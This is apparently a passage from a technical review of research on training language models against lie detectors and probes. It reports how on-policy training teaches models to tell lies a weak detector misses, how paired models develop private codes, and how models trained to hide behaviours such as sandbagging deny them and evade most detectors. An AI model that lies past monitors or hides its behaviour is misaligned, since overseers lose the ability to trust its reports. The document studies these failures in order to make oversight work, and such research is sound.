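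Cundy and Gleave imagine a company with cheap labellers, who can't spot lies and prefer them to the truth, and expensive labellers, who can spot them. The company uses expensive labels on 5% of the data to fit a linear lie detector on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The detector then scans the rest, and an expensive labeller reviews whatever it flags. In the simulated labels, a truthful answer is worth 1, a flagged lie −1 and an unflagged lie 2, so the labels rank an unflagged lie above the truth about 73% of the time.

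The researchers trained some models directly on these pairs with DPO. They trained others with GRPO, using a reward model that had been trained to predict the preferences from text. The detector labelled the data once, using the original model's activations, so it was never applied to the activations of the model being trained. GPT-4o judged the honesty of the trained models' answers.

The outcome depended heavily on how many lies the detector caught:

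| Training method | Lies the detector caught when labelling | Answers from the trained model that were lies |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

For comparison, the original model lied in 22% of its answers, mostly where the background information included an instruction to lie or where the lie was trivial. With GRPO, the trained models switched abruptly from mostly deceptive to mostly honest once the detector caught enough lies, with the threshold between 60% and 75% depending on the reward model. A reward model trained on the exact reward values was better at identifying the lies the detector missed, so producing an honest model required a more accurate detector.

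A weak detector leaves many unflagged lies in the data, so the reward model has many examples of them to learn from. GRPO then samples eight answers to each question and reinforces the ones that resemble those lies. This is on-policy training, meaning the model learns from its own answers. DPO is off-policy here because the model trains on only one fixed pair of answers per question, so it can't try new ways to avoid the detector. DPO models lied more as the detector got worse, but their lie rate stayed below 25% for realistic detectors.

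The strength of the KL penalty also mattered. If a model maximises average reward minus β times the KL term, the best possible solution gives each response a probability proportional to

π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β)

where π₀(y) is its probability before training. Suppose a model starts out telling the truth 60% of the time, telling lies that the detector would flag 39% of the time, and telling lies that it would miss 1% of the time. With the rewards above, the best solutions are:

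| β | Truth | Flagged lies | Unflagged lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 8% | 4% |
| 0.3 | 68% | Under 0.1% | 32% |
| 0.1 | 0.3% | Under 0.1% | 99.7% |

At every β, unflagged lies get a higher reward than truthful answers. A large β keeps them rare only because they were rare at the start. The table is idealised, because in practice a learned reward model is imperfect and training may stop short of the best solution.

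The experiments showed the same tendency. With a detector that caught about 68% of lies, GRPO models told undetected lies about 90% of the time when β was below 0.05, and the deception rate fell toward zero as β rose. With a detector that caught about 91%, β made much less difference. In DPO, β had no significant effect. At very small β, the text also became strange. With β at 0.001, all the answers followed one template, opening with a statement that the model was responding with caution and then giving vague "initial reports".

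Many of the deceptive GRPO models' lies scored below the threshold used in training but still well above truthful answers. A stricter threshold could have caught many of them, but it would also have raised more false alarms.

Cundy and Gleave recommend detectors that catch more than 90% of lies, off-policy training, a strong KL penalty toward a model known to be honest, and a held-out monitor to check the result. Some of this advice may be hard to follow. They note that developers of reasoning models use ever smaller values of β, the weight on the KL penalty, and that larger reward models may need fewer examples to learn what a detector misses. Their detector's task was also easier because it was fitted on the same kind of data that it labelled. Catching 90% of lies in new situations would be much harder.

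### A frozen copy as the grader

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used a frozen copy to reduce hallucinations (false claims presented as fact) in Gemma-3-12B-IT. Like the harmfulness experiment, this work came from Goodfire. The prompts came from a set of about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers on subjects such as biology, law and history.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, labelled the claims in Gemma's answers as supported or false. The labels therefore record truth, and the probes learn to detect false claims whether or not the model believes them. The probes were not linear, because they learn how much weight to give each token. The pipeline has four steps:

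1. One probe finds the factual claims in an answer, and another estimates whether each claim is false.
2. When a claim looks false, the model has to decide, in a separate context, whether to keep it, retract it or correct it, and write a suitable response.
3. The frozen copy of Gemma reads that response. One probe grades retractions and another grades corrections.
4. Reinforcement learning uses the grade as a reward, after multiplying it by the frozen copy's own ratings of whether the response is readable and on topic.

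Because of the multiplication in the last step, gibberish with a good probe score earns little reward. Checking the same responses with Gemini and web search over 300 training steps would have cost about $344,000, compared with about $3,800 for the probes.

The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Most of that came from correcting answers as the model wrote them. If the original model made 1,000 false claims, the reduction would break down like this:

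| Source of the reduction | False claims removed |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims by itself | 100 |
| Corrections placed in the answer prevent later errors | 350 |
| Corrections and retractions deal with the flagged claims themselves | 130 |
| Total | 580 |

The system reached these figures by writing 32 candidate corrections for each flagged claim and using the probes to choose one. Only the 10% in the top row is a change in what the model writes unaided. The trained model made about as many factual claims per answer as the original (63.4 versus 63.6), so the 10% did not come from saying less. Much of the 35% in the next row comes from the system's design. Goodfire's online summary, *Features as Rewards*, reports that placing corrections in the answer achieved a 24.9% reduction of this kind with the original, untrained model.

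Prasad and colleagues also tested whether the reward probes still worked on the trained model. They used the probes to choose among candidate corrections, once with activations from the frozen copy and once with activations from the trained model. The rates of successful corrections and retractions were essentially the same either way, so an operator could run the probes on the trained model and discard the copy. Goodfire takes this as evidence that the model could change its behaviour more easily than its representations.

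A simpler explanation, suggested by the derivation, is that the reward came from the copy, so the gradient never pushed the model to hide anything in its own activations. The more serious risk is that the model would learn to write wrong corrections that register as right in the copy. The main evidence against this is that the share of corrections Gemini judged successful rose during training. But Gemini had also labelled the probes' training data, so any mistake it tends to make could have affected both the reward and the test. The researchers audited some of its labels by hand to guard against this.

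The test of the reward probes used one seed and a run of 360 steps. The probes that flag false claims performed less well on the trained model. At a fixed threshold, about 85% of the claims they flagged were false, but they caught only 56% of the false claims. Prasad and colleagues say it is plausible that a model would learn to evade the frozen copy's probes with longer training.

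## Training a model to keep chosen information readable

Developers who include a probe's score in a loss or a reward usually want the model to do less of something. They can also train the model to keep an internal state easy to read, whether or not that state is a good one. A lie that the probe detects then adds almost nothing to the loss, so training does not push the model to disguise it.

The loss for this is the one that fits an ordinary probe: −log σ(z) for a dishonest example and −log(1 − σ(z)) for an honest one. In ordinary probing, only the probe's weights w and constant b change. Here the gradient continues into the model and changes the activations too. The table compares this loss with the hinge penalty from *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, using the earlier example in which dishonest tokens score +2 and honest ones −2:

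| Change in the activations | Dishonest score | Honest score | Hinge penalty per dishonest token | Average readability loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +2 | −2 | 3 | 0.13 |
| Both classes shift down by 3 | −1 | −5 | 0 | 0.66 |
| The classes move apart | +4 | −4 | 5 | 0.02 |

The common shift, previously the easy way to escape the penalty, now raises the loss. If b adjusts to cancel the shift, the loss only returns to 0.13. Moving the classes apart lowers the readability loss but raises the hinge penalty.

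Fel and colleagues distinguish two other rules that a developer might impose through a model's activations. The first forbids the model to express a concept, and the second forbids it to rely on the concept. Under the second rule, a model that screens job applications may represent an applicant's gender as long as its score doesn't depend on it. Readability training requires the model to represent the concept in an accessible form but doesn't restrict how the model uses it. So this training doesn't make a model honest, and it helps only if someone reads the probe's output and acts on it.

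### Explanations that are hard to check

The most detailed test of this idea is RECAP, which Dingeto published in July 2026 as a repair for a different tool, the natural-language autoencoder. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced that tool at Anthropic. It translates an activation into a few short paragraphs of English, using two models that both start as copies of the one under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives the activation in place of a word and writes an explanation. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the explanation and tries to produce the original activation. Training reduces the average of

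‖h − ĥ‖²

where h is the original activation and ĥ is the reconstruction. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a closer reconstruction.

The explanations can be useful. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to finish a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the explanation at the line break already mentioned "rabbit", the rhyme the model went on to use. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test in which an auditing agent had to find a hidden motivation that researchers had trained into a model. The agent succeeded in 12 to 15% of attempts with these explanations. Without them it succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools.

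But the explanations also contain false details. For a text about Korean historical records, one explanation included a specific source, the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", that wasn't in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the objective doesn't require explanations to relate to what the activation contains. They recommend reading explanations for their themes and trusting a specific claim more if it recurs across several tokens. The method also takes a lot of compute because it generates about 500 tokens per activation, whereas a linear probe needs one weighted sum.

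Dingeto tested how much the reconstruction score depends on individual claims by changing one claim in an explanation, such as a name, and measuring how far the score fell. On a public autoencoder for Qwen-2.5-7B, the reconstructions scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, yet the score depended on only about 2% of the specific claims. The true share is probably higher, because the same kind of test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Still, a false detail would usually not lower the verbaliser's score.

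In small artificial models, Dingeto found that the verbaliser and reconstructor had developed a private code, in which false words in an explanation carried information unrelated to their meaning. One story was about Mia, who was in a forest with a compass. The explanation put her at a market with a mirror, but the reconstruction still scored 0.94. Changing "market" or "mirror" to another word lowered the score, so the reconstructor was relying on these words. The code appeared in all five standard runs. When Dingeto substituted a reconstructor that had not trained with the verbaliser, the score mostly stopped depending on the coded words.

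Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of such codes in Claude's autoencoders. Paraphrasing the explanations or translating them into French barely worsened the reconstruction. The Qwen explanations also still worked after paraphrasing. The codes may occur only in small models with fixed templates, but false details occur in both settings.

### Why matching a reconstruction erases content

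In Dingeto's experiments, training a model to move its activations closer to their reconstructions erased information at every strength tested, although training the studied model this way would be a natural repair.

Suppose an activation has two entries. The first records that the text is an adventure story, and the second is +1 if the story takes place in a forest and −1 if it takes place at a market. The explanation conveys the genre but not the place. The reconstructor can get the first entry right, but its best guess for the second is the average, 0. For a forest story the two vectors are

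h = (1, 1) and ĥ = (1, 0)

and the squared distance between them is 1. The studied model can bring this to zero by making the second entry 0 for every story. No probe could then tell forests from markets at that layer.

The language-modelling loss keeps the activations from becoming the same for every story only if the model needs the story's location at that point to predict later words. In Dingeto's runs, it offered little protection. Dingeto compares the effect to a known problem in self-supervised learning, where a network trained to match its own outputs can end up giving the same output for every input. Targets from outside the model avoid this problem. If the correct answer is "forest" for half of the stories and "market" for the rest, an activation that is the same for all of them can't be used to predict which answer is correct.

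### How RECAP works

RECAP stands for Readable Encodings via Co-trained Auxiliary Predictors. The predictors are linear classifiers, which Dingeto calls heads, and the method has four steps:

1. Choose the content to keep readable, and the layer at which to read it.
2. Attach heads that predict this content from the activation at that layer. The correct answers y come from the text itself, not from the model.
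3. Train the model and the heads together on a combined loss.
4. Ignore the heads when measuring the result. Fit fresh probes on activations from held-out text and report only their accuracy.

The combined loss is

L = L_LM + w · L_head(h, y)

where L_LM is the usual loss for predicting the next token and w sets how much the heads count. (This w is a single number, not a probe's list of weights.) The last step guards against a model and a head that adapt to each other while the content stays out of reach for anyone else, much as the verbaliser and reconstructor did with their private codes.

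Dingeto first tried this on small transformers trained from scratch on template stories. In each story, a name, a place and an object appear before the point where the heads read the activation, and an activity and an ending appear after it. With RECAP, fresh probes recovered the designated content perfectly in all five runs. The language-modelling loss rose by 0.001 nats, which means the model gave the correct next token about 0.1% less probability on average. As expected, the heads could not predict the activity or the ending, because the model had not yet read them.

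The explanations also improved. New autoencoders trained on these models almost always stated the designated content correctly, and the private codes disappeared. Dingeto also built a simple monitor that flags an explanation's claim when a confident probe disagrees with it. On the standard model, the probes were rarely confident enough, and the monitor caught 27 of 733 false claims about content that came before the reading point. On the RECAP model, the explanations made no false claims of this kind, and the probes could confirm every claim about that content.

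### The cost on a pretrained model

Template stories are easy because each slot has at most 20 possible values. Dingeto next continued pretraining Pythia-160M, a small open model, on 500 million tokens of ordinary text. The heads read layer 6 and predicted whether each of a chosen set of content words had occurred in the preceding 64 tokens. They also predicted which of these words, if any, was eight tokens back.

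| Designated words | Head loss | Weight w | Added language-modelling loss (nats) | Fresh probe's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 0.77–0.80 |
| 8 | Unbalanced | 1.0 | 0.047 | 1.00 |
| 64 | Unbalanced | 1.0 | 0.064 | 0.95–0.97 |
| 64 | Balanced | 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.97–0.99 |
| 512 | Balanced | 1.0 | 0.14–0.20 | 0.97–0.99 |

The harm to next-token prediction from keeping 64 words readable with the balanced loss is indistinguishable from zero, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.015 to +0.034 over three seeds. With 512 words, the model gives the correct next token 13 to 18% less probability on average, which is a large drop. Dingeto attributes it to fitting 512 targets into an activation with 768 entries. But the 512-word run also gave the heads ten times as much weight as the 64-word runs above, so we can't tell from the table how much of the extra harm comes from the number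 of words.

The table omits a run with 512 words and an unbalanced loss because it failed. The heads minimised their training loss, but a fresh probe could read none of the designated content. Most of the 512 words are absent from most passages, so the heads could get a low loss by predicting that every word was absent. For a word that occurs in one passage out of 100, a head that ignores the activation and always predicts a 1% probability has an average loss of 0.056, compared with 0.69 for a head that always predicts 50%.

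Balancing gives positive examples more weight the rarer they are. In the same example, one passage that contains the word counts as much as 100 that don't. Always answering "1%" now has a loss of about 4.6, compared with 1.4 for always answering "50%", and a head can do well only by using the activation. Balancing fixed the run with 512 words. The problem matters for honesty because lies are also rare in ordinary text. A developer who watched only the training loss would have mistaken the failed run for a success.

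The choice of layer for the heads mattered less. At layer 9, fresh probes reached AUCs of 0.95 to 0.98, with about the same small downside. Most of the loss of readability described earlier, under fine-tuning without the heads, occurred within the first 250 steps. Fine-tuning on new text from the original source reduced readability just as much over 2,000 steps, so the loss was not due to a change of subject matter. When Dingeto applied the head loss at every tenth step, the AUCs for two groups of words were still 0.85 and 0.90 after 2,000 steps. A developer would therefore have to continue some form of the head training through every later stage.

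### Readable, but perhaps unused

The Pythia experiments included an attack on the monitor, in which an adversary replaces a true word in an explanation with whichever false word most improves the reconstruction score. These false words lowered the score about 87% less than random ones would. A probe on the RECAP model's activations still separated them from true words with an AUC of 0.95, while the probe on the standard model fell to 0.51. However, the adversary edits only the explanation and can't change the activation that the probe reads, as a model in training can.

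The protection also covers only the 64 designated words. For words just outside the list, the monitor's AUC was 0.66 on the RECAP model and 0.70 on the standard one, even for randomly chosen lies.

A more basic limit is that a readable fact may play no part in what the model does. When Dingeto replaced activations at the layer that the heads read, the model's behaviour barely changed. A model can satisfy the head loss by copying recent words into a part of the activation that later layers ignore. This is harmless when the information is only a record of which words occurred. If the same happened with honesty, the overseer would be reading a label that only the head uses and that might not match whatever produces the model's lies.

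Developers can tie readable content to a model's output by using it to calculate that output. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, did this for Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from the company Guide Labs. They labelled over a trillion tokens with about 33,000 concepts and placed a concept module between the model's last layer and its output. Each possible token's score is the sum of contributions from individual concepts and a remainder, so anyone can see how much a concept contributed, or change its contribution and see the effect.

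In scaling experiments, this design reduced performance only slightly, and the loss did not grow over a thousandfold range of computing power. Steerling came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times more computation. This is much stronger evidence than experiments on Pythia-160M could provide that a model of useful size can be made readable without losing much performance. However, the remainder can still carry information that no concept covers, and the concepts describe the content of text.

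RECAP has the same limitation. Its targets were words and facts in text, not beliefs or intentions. Checking whether "forest" occurred in the last 64 tokens is easy and leaves no doubt, but there is no such check for whether a model believes what it is saying.

### Training Llama to lie detectably

*Inverting the Most Forbidden Technique*, a small experiment posted on an AI safety forum, did focus on deception. It used Apollo Research's code to fit a linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B, with the roleplaying scenarios as training data. The probe worked well on held-out scenarios of the same type and on instructions to be honest or dishonest, reasonably well on paired prompts with and without a motive to lie, and poorly on the insider-trading scenario.

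The author then froze the probe and fine-tuned the model with LoRA on the same roleplaying examples. The loss combined the probe's classification loss with a KL penalty. In earlier attempts without the penalty, the model soon stopped producing coherent text.

Detection improved on held-out role-play scenarios, so the model had not just memorised its training examples. But detection got worse on deception elicited in other ways. The signal that the model made easier to read predicts deception in this dataset but not in the others. It could be a quirk of the role-play scenarios, or a real sign of one kind of deception that is rare elsewhere. The author gave odds of 5 to 1 in favour of the quirk.

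Reducing the adapter's rank from 64 to 32 kept the gain on role-play and recovered some, but not all, of the performance lost on other kinds of deception. An adapter with fewer trainable parameters is less able to learn a new signal specific to one dataset, which fits the author's view that the model had overfitted.

The post is weak evidence that training erased the signs of other kinds of deception, because the author tested the fine-tuned model only with the original probe. Those signs may have moved to other directions, where a newly trained probe would find them. The post is better evidence about the choice of training data. Dingeto wanted to read exactly the words designated in RECAP, so overfitting to them did no harm. Examples of deception, however, only represent a wider category, and training on them can strengthen features specific to those examples.

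### Making the written reasoning more informative

An October 2026 study avoided labels altogether. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, trained reasoning models so that the reasoning they write before an answer tells a reader more about what the answer will be. For each prompt x, the model writes several pairs of reasoning z and output o. Each pair earns the reward

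(1/length of o) · [ log π(o|x,z) − log( average of π(o|x,z′) ) ]

where the average runs over all the reasoning texts z′ sampled for that prompt. Suppose there are two such texts, and an output has probability 0.9 after the first and 0.1 after the second. The average is 0.5, so before the division by length the first text earns log(0.9/0.5), or 0.59. If the output were equally likely after both, the reward would be zero, because the reasoning would reveal nothing about the output that the prompt didn't.

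The method caps the highest rewards so that training concentrates on the least informative reasoning. It also limits how much the outputs that follow a given piece of reasoning can change, which discourages the model from giving words new private meanings. Training uses no monitor, so the model gets no information about how to evade one.

Anwar and colleagues applied this to a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, using three collections of harmful requests. They stopped the model partway through its reasoning and used a linear probe on the last token's activation to predict whether the response would be safe. The probe's balanced accuracy rose on all three:

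| Benchmark | Unsafe responses, before → after | Probe's balanced accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 25.7% → 19.0% | 71.4% → 80.2% |
| StrongREJECT | 31.1% → 22.4% | 74.1% → 77.1% |
| SORRY-Bench | 21.9% → 22.8% | 68.5% → 73.6% |

The training objective had no term for the activations. The probe probably improved because the activation partly summarises the reasoning so far, and that reasoning is now a better guide to what follows. On two of the benchmarks, the model also behaved differently after training, so its responses may have been easier to classify. SORRY-Bench is the cleaner test because the rate of unsafe responses hardly changed, and the probe improved by about five points on it.

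These probes predicted safety, not honesty. Another experiment in the study involved lying, but its monitor read text rather than activations. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, had learned to deny known product defects to customers and to keep signs of this out of its reasoning. After the new training, its rate of false denials fell from 55.6% to 24.5%, and the monitor caught 93.1% of them, up from 39.5%. The final denial rate varied a lot between runs. The drop in false denials is a benefit here, but the researchers never rewarded honesty, so it also shows that the method doesn't reliably make behaviour readable without changing it.

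### A sketch of an honesty version

The following design is a sketch assembled from these results, not a tested method. It would fine-tune a finished assistant model on the loss

L = w · L_head(h, y) + β · KL

where the head is a linear probe trained together with the model, and y records whether a response is a knowing falsehood. The training examples would be fixed transcripts, some of which contain lies. The usual loss for predicting the next token should not apply to those lies, because it would teach the model to tell them.

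RECAP used the language-modelling loss to protect the model's abilities, but a KL term may be preferable for fine-tuning. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) describes training LoRA adapters together with a probe that detects invented names and other entities. A KL penalty gave a smooth trade-off between detection and changes in the model's outputs, while a language-modelling penalty had erratic effects, and increasing it sometimes made the outputs change more.

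Labelling knowing falsehoods requires outside evidence of what the model believes. Smith and colleagues doubt that instructed role-play is reliably deceptive. If all the positive examples were instructed role-play, the head could succeed by making the assigned role more readable, which may have happened with Llama 3.1 8B. The data would therefore need lies the model told without being instructed to. It would also need harmless fiction and true answers from characters with a motive to lie, both labelled as honest. Pairs with identical wording, such as a true and a false denial of the same goal, would stop the head from relying on the words. If lies are a small share of the examples, the loss also needs the balancing that fixed RECAP's run with 512 words.

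A middle layer is a good first choice for attaching the head, because probes at later layers sometimes follow the model's output instead of the correct answer. The developer should also fit probes at layers that had no head during training. If honesty is readable only at the layer with the head, the model may have added a label there without changing anything else. Swapping the activations of honest and dishonest responses at that layer would test whether the model uses the information the head reads.

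**Side effects.** The easiest side effects to measure are changes in the language-modelling loss on held-out text and the KL divergence from the original model. The developer also needs to know whether the model now lies more or less often, since the objective doesn't control this, and whether harmless fiction sets off more false alarms. Each measurement needs a control model, fine-tuned for the same number of steps on the same transcripts but with w set to zero. Otherwise a change caused by the fine-tuning itself could be mistaken for an effect of the head. The side effects would also recur, because later training would probably gradually erase the signal unless the head loss continued at intervals. If a later stage also rewarded low scores from the head, the model would again be under pressure to disguise lies.

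Fresh probes, fitted on labelled transcripts that the head never saw, would measure readability during development. The head's own accuracy should not count as a result. At least one other detector should not inform any decision, including the choice of w, the layer and the checkpoint, because repeatedly picking the run on which a detector scores best is a weak form of training on it. Developers should also leave whole kinds of deception out of training, for example by training on role-play and false denials, then testing on concealed insider trading and sabotage. The main result would be the share of lies caught at a 1% false-positive rate on the kinds left out, compared with the control model. An improvement only on the kinds used in training would repeat the result from Llama 3.1 8B.

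## When a high probe score does not show that honesty can be monitored

If a fresh probe has a high AUC, honesty is still linearly readable after training, but an overseer might not be able to catch the model lying. Researchers fit the probe on labelled lies from the model they are testing, whereas an overseer has to catch lies that nobody has labelled.

### Why readable does not mean monitorable

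1. To label examples for a fresh probe, researchers must already know which responses are lies, for example because they trained the model to tell them.
2. An overseer looking for unknown lies has no such labels. The overseer has to use labelled lies of another kind, such as lies that the model told on instruction.
3. A probe fitted on instructed lies finds whatever separates them from honest text. It catches the unknown lies only if they differ from honest text in a similar way.
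4. The overseer also has to set the threshold without any examples of the unknown lies.

Suppose activations have two entries, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. Honest responses lie around (0, 0), instructed lies around (2, 0), and lies that the model learned to tell in training around (0.5, 2). A researcher and an overseer each fit a probe and set its threshold to flag 1% of honest responses:

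| Who fits the probe | Labelled lies used | AUC on learned lies | Learned lies caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Learned lies | 0.998 | 96% |
| Overseer | Instructed lies | 0.76 | 9% |

The overseer's probe has an AUC of 0.998 on instructed lies, so a test on more instructed lies would not reveal the problem.

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that on trials where a model gave a wrong answer, a linear probe on the last layer found the correct one 73.9% of the time, 37 times the chance rate. This probe would not help an overseer, because it was trained on the correct answers to such trials, and an overseer who had those could simply compare them with the model's output.

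### Thirteen models trained to lie

In June 2026, Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute tested lie detectors under roughly the conditions an overseer would face. They trained 13 reasoning models, each to hide one of seven behaviours. They used two base models, Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, and dropped one combination that didn't lie consistently enough. The behaviours were secretly assuming that the user is a woman, secretly assuming that the user is a man, inventing citations about AI safety, deliberately failing maths questions in English, self-promotion, steering users away from harming animals, and flattering Anthropic researchers. Each model denies its behaviour when asked.

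To make each model, the researchers described the behaviour in a system prompt and had the base model answer about 2,000 questions with that prompt. GPT-5.5 made small edits to the transcripts, and the researchers then fine-tuned the model on them without the prompt.

The researchers kept only lies where the model's written reasoning clearly showed the contrary belief. In one example, the model reasoned that the user is female and that it should deny knowing this. Because the models had been trained on reasoning like this, they might have been repeating it by rote, so the researchers also tested whether some of the beliefs affected the models' behaviour on unfamiliar tasks. A model that believes the user is a woman should translate "I went to the bakery" into French with the feminine "allée". The gender models acted on their belief in 60% of such cases with Qwen 3.5 and 78% with Qwen 3.6.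 On 94% of new maths questions, the maths models reasoned about underperforming.

The study compared four detectors:

- a chain-of-thought judge, in which GPT-5.5 Pro reads the model's reasoning and answer and rates how likely it is that the model lied
- the Apollo probe, fitted on pairs of honest and deceptive instructions
- the Did-You-Lie probe, which reads the activation where the model answers yes or no to "did you lie in the last message?"
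- an unrelated-questions classifier, which uses the probabilities the model gives to "yes" and "no" on 50 questions that have nothing to do with the lie

The results on prompted lies were encouraging. The researchers used 64 prompts to instruct 31 open-weight models, with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, to lie about trivia that the models could answer correctly. All four detectors tended to work better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. For instance, the Apollo probe's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and its accuracy on honest responses) was 0.64 on Qwen3-4B and 0.95 on the much larger GLM-4.7.

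On the models trained to lie, every detector except the judge did much worse (the figures are medians):

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained liars | AUC, prompted lies | AUC, trained liars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

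Drift in the activations can't explain these drops, because the researchers refitted all three detectors on current activations from each model trained to lie. But the labels for refitting came from prompted lies.

The Apollo probe's AUC was still 0.75, but at the threshold the researchers had set to flag 1% of ordinary responses, its balanced accuracy was 0.52, barely above chance. If the false-positive rate stayed at 1%, the probe caught about 5% of the lies.

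The researchers gave a Qwen 3.5 without fine-tuning the gender behaviour as a system prompt, to test whether the training or the type of lie caused the drops. The Apollo probe and the unrelated-questions classifier still did little better than chance, so they fail on this type of lie even without fine-tuning. The Did-You-Lie probe's balanced accuracy was 0.85, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its drop on the trained gender models.

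The chain-of-thought judge had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained liars, but the way the researchers chose the lies inflates this figure. Suppose a model tells 100 lies and its reasoning reveals 60 of them. A judge that catches 54 of those 60 and none of the rest has caught 54% of the lies. If the researchers first discard the 40 that the reasoning doesn't reveal, the same judge appears to catch 90%. Some selection of this kind is hard to avoid, because proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a form of lie detection.

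Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes, though they may be useful alongside other auditing tools. The models they trained to lie come from two closely related base models and probably still resemble models that are following a prompt. Models that learn to lie in other ways could be easier or harder to detect.

The researchers also found a problem with the high recall that Apollo Research reported for its original probe. Apollo's released code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens rather than the average score of each response. With the threshold set as Apollo's paper describes, recall on the roleplaying test fell from 96% to 73.2%.

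### Better probes on the same models

Hollinsworth and colleagues retested the seven behaviours on Qwen 3.6 with probes trained on FIBS, their large and varied dataset. FIBS contains no labelled lies from these models, so this was also a test of monitoring. With the models' reasoning visible, their small transformer probe had a median AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.75 for the Did-You-Lie probe. Linear probes trained on the same data had medians between 0.74 and 0.86, depending on the layer, so part of the improvement comes from the more complex design.

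They then hid the reasoning and added Bird Labs, the model that secretly promotes a cloud provider. The transformer probe's median AUC across the eight models was 0.91, but its median recall at a 2% false-positive rate was only 40%. Recall ranged from 94% on Bird Labs to 5% on the model that deliberately fails maths questions.

A much simpler method did about as well, with a median AUC of 0.91 and a median recall of 39%. The researchers asked each model whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities it assigned to admitting and denying the lie.

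On the maths model, the probe's AUC rose from 0.63 to 0.93 when the conversation already contained an example of the model deliberately failing a maths question. The researchers suggest that the model may not believe it has the hidden goal until it sees one. An overseer who got a low score wouldn't know whether the model was honest, was wrong about itself, or was telling a lie the probe missed.

### Models fine-tuned on wrong answers

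A newly trained probe can also score near-perfectly by detecting a difference that isn't present during monitoring. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Vahideh Zolfaghari fine-tuned two copies of each of five models with 1.4 to 9 billion parameters. One copy learned correct answers to TruthfulQA questions, and the other learned plausible wrong answers. Zolfaghari then tested whether linear probes could tell the "honest" copy's activations from the "dishonest" copy's.

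Before fine-tuning, the best probe AUC for each model was between 0.725 and 0.838. Fine-tuning raised it to at least 0.9997 on every model, and on four of the five it reached 1.000 within the first three layers. But all the "dishonest" activations came from one copy of the model and all the "honest" ones from the other, so a probe could get the same score just by distinguishing the two copies.

Suppose fine-tuning adds a constant vector to every activation, v₁ in the honest copy and v₂ in the dishonest one. If both copies read the same text, their scores differ by

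w·(h + v₂) − w·(h + v₁) = w·(v₂ − v₁)

whatever the text says. Pointing w along v₂ − v₁ makes this difference large, so the probe can separate the copies without reading anything about honesty. An overseer, however, monitors one model. Every activation then contains the same added vector, a common shift that does nothing to separate true answers from false ones.

Zolfaghari tested for this by fine-tuning two more copies of each model on random data unrelated to honesty. A linear probe distinguished these control copies with an AUC of 0.99 to 1.00 from the first layer onward. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) also reports that fine-tuning leaves detectable traces in a model's activations.

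The direction that separated the control copies was almost perpendicular to the honesty direction, with an average cosine below 0.05. Zolfaghari takes this as evidence that the two signals are largely separate. The evidence is weak because each adapter may leave its own trace, so the direction that separates two control copies doesn't have to match the one that separates the honest copy from the dishonest one.

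The study's other controls rule out simpler explanations:

| Control | AUC | Explanation it makes unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the labels | 0.495–0.500 | The test gives high scores for any labels |
| Use only response length | 0.487–0.522 | The probe reads length |
| Use only variety of vocabulary | 0.577–0.591 | The probe relies mainly on variety of vocabulary |
| Keep both answers to a question in the same part of the data | Falls by at most 0.019 | The probe remembers questions |
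| Test on MMLU, a set of exam questions | 0.91–1.00 | The signal exists only on TruthfulQA |

A probe could pass all of these tests merely by telling the two copies apart. Even the MMLU questions went through the same two copies, so any traces of the fine-tuning would still be there.

When Zolfaghari reworded the questions, the AUC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59. This drop is hard to explain if the probe was recognising the copies by a constant trace, because such a trace should survive rewording. The probe may have depended on the questions' exact wording. However, the result is hard to interpret because the original computing environment was lost, so this test may have used adapters with different settings.

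Pushing activations along the honesty direction also gave no clear evidence that the direction affects answers. The share of wrong answers rose and fell irregularly, and strong pushes often made the models repeat themselves. Zolfaghari doesn't claim that the "dishonest" copies know the right answers, so their wrong answers may not be lies.

A better test compares true and false statements from the same model, as Hollinsworth and colleagues did when they compared each model's false denials with its honest ones.

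### Tests for a claim of preserved readability

A developer should run six tests before claiming that honesty stayed readable through training in a way that helps an overseer. None of the training experiments described so far included all six.

| Test | Mistake it catches |
|---|---|
| Try new kinds of deception | The probe has learned features of its training examples, not of lying in general |
| Use probes that played no part in training | The model evades one detector and the developer takes this for honesty |
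| Report recall at a low false-positive rate | The developer takes a good ranking for a working alarm |
| Shuffle labels within each source of data | The probe recognises the scenario or the model, not the lie |
| Verify beliefs | The labels count mistakes, habits or role-play as lies |
| Check that the state affects the answer | The developer has preserved information that the model doesn't use |

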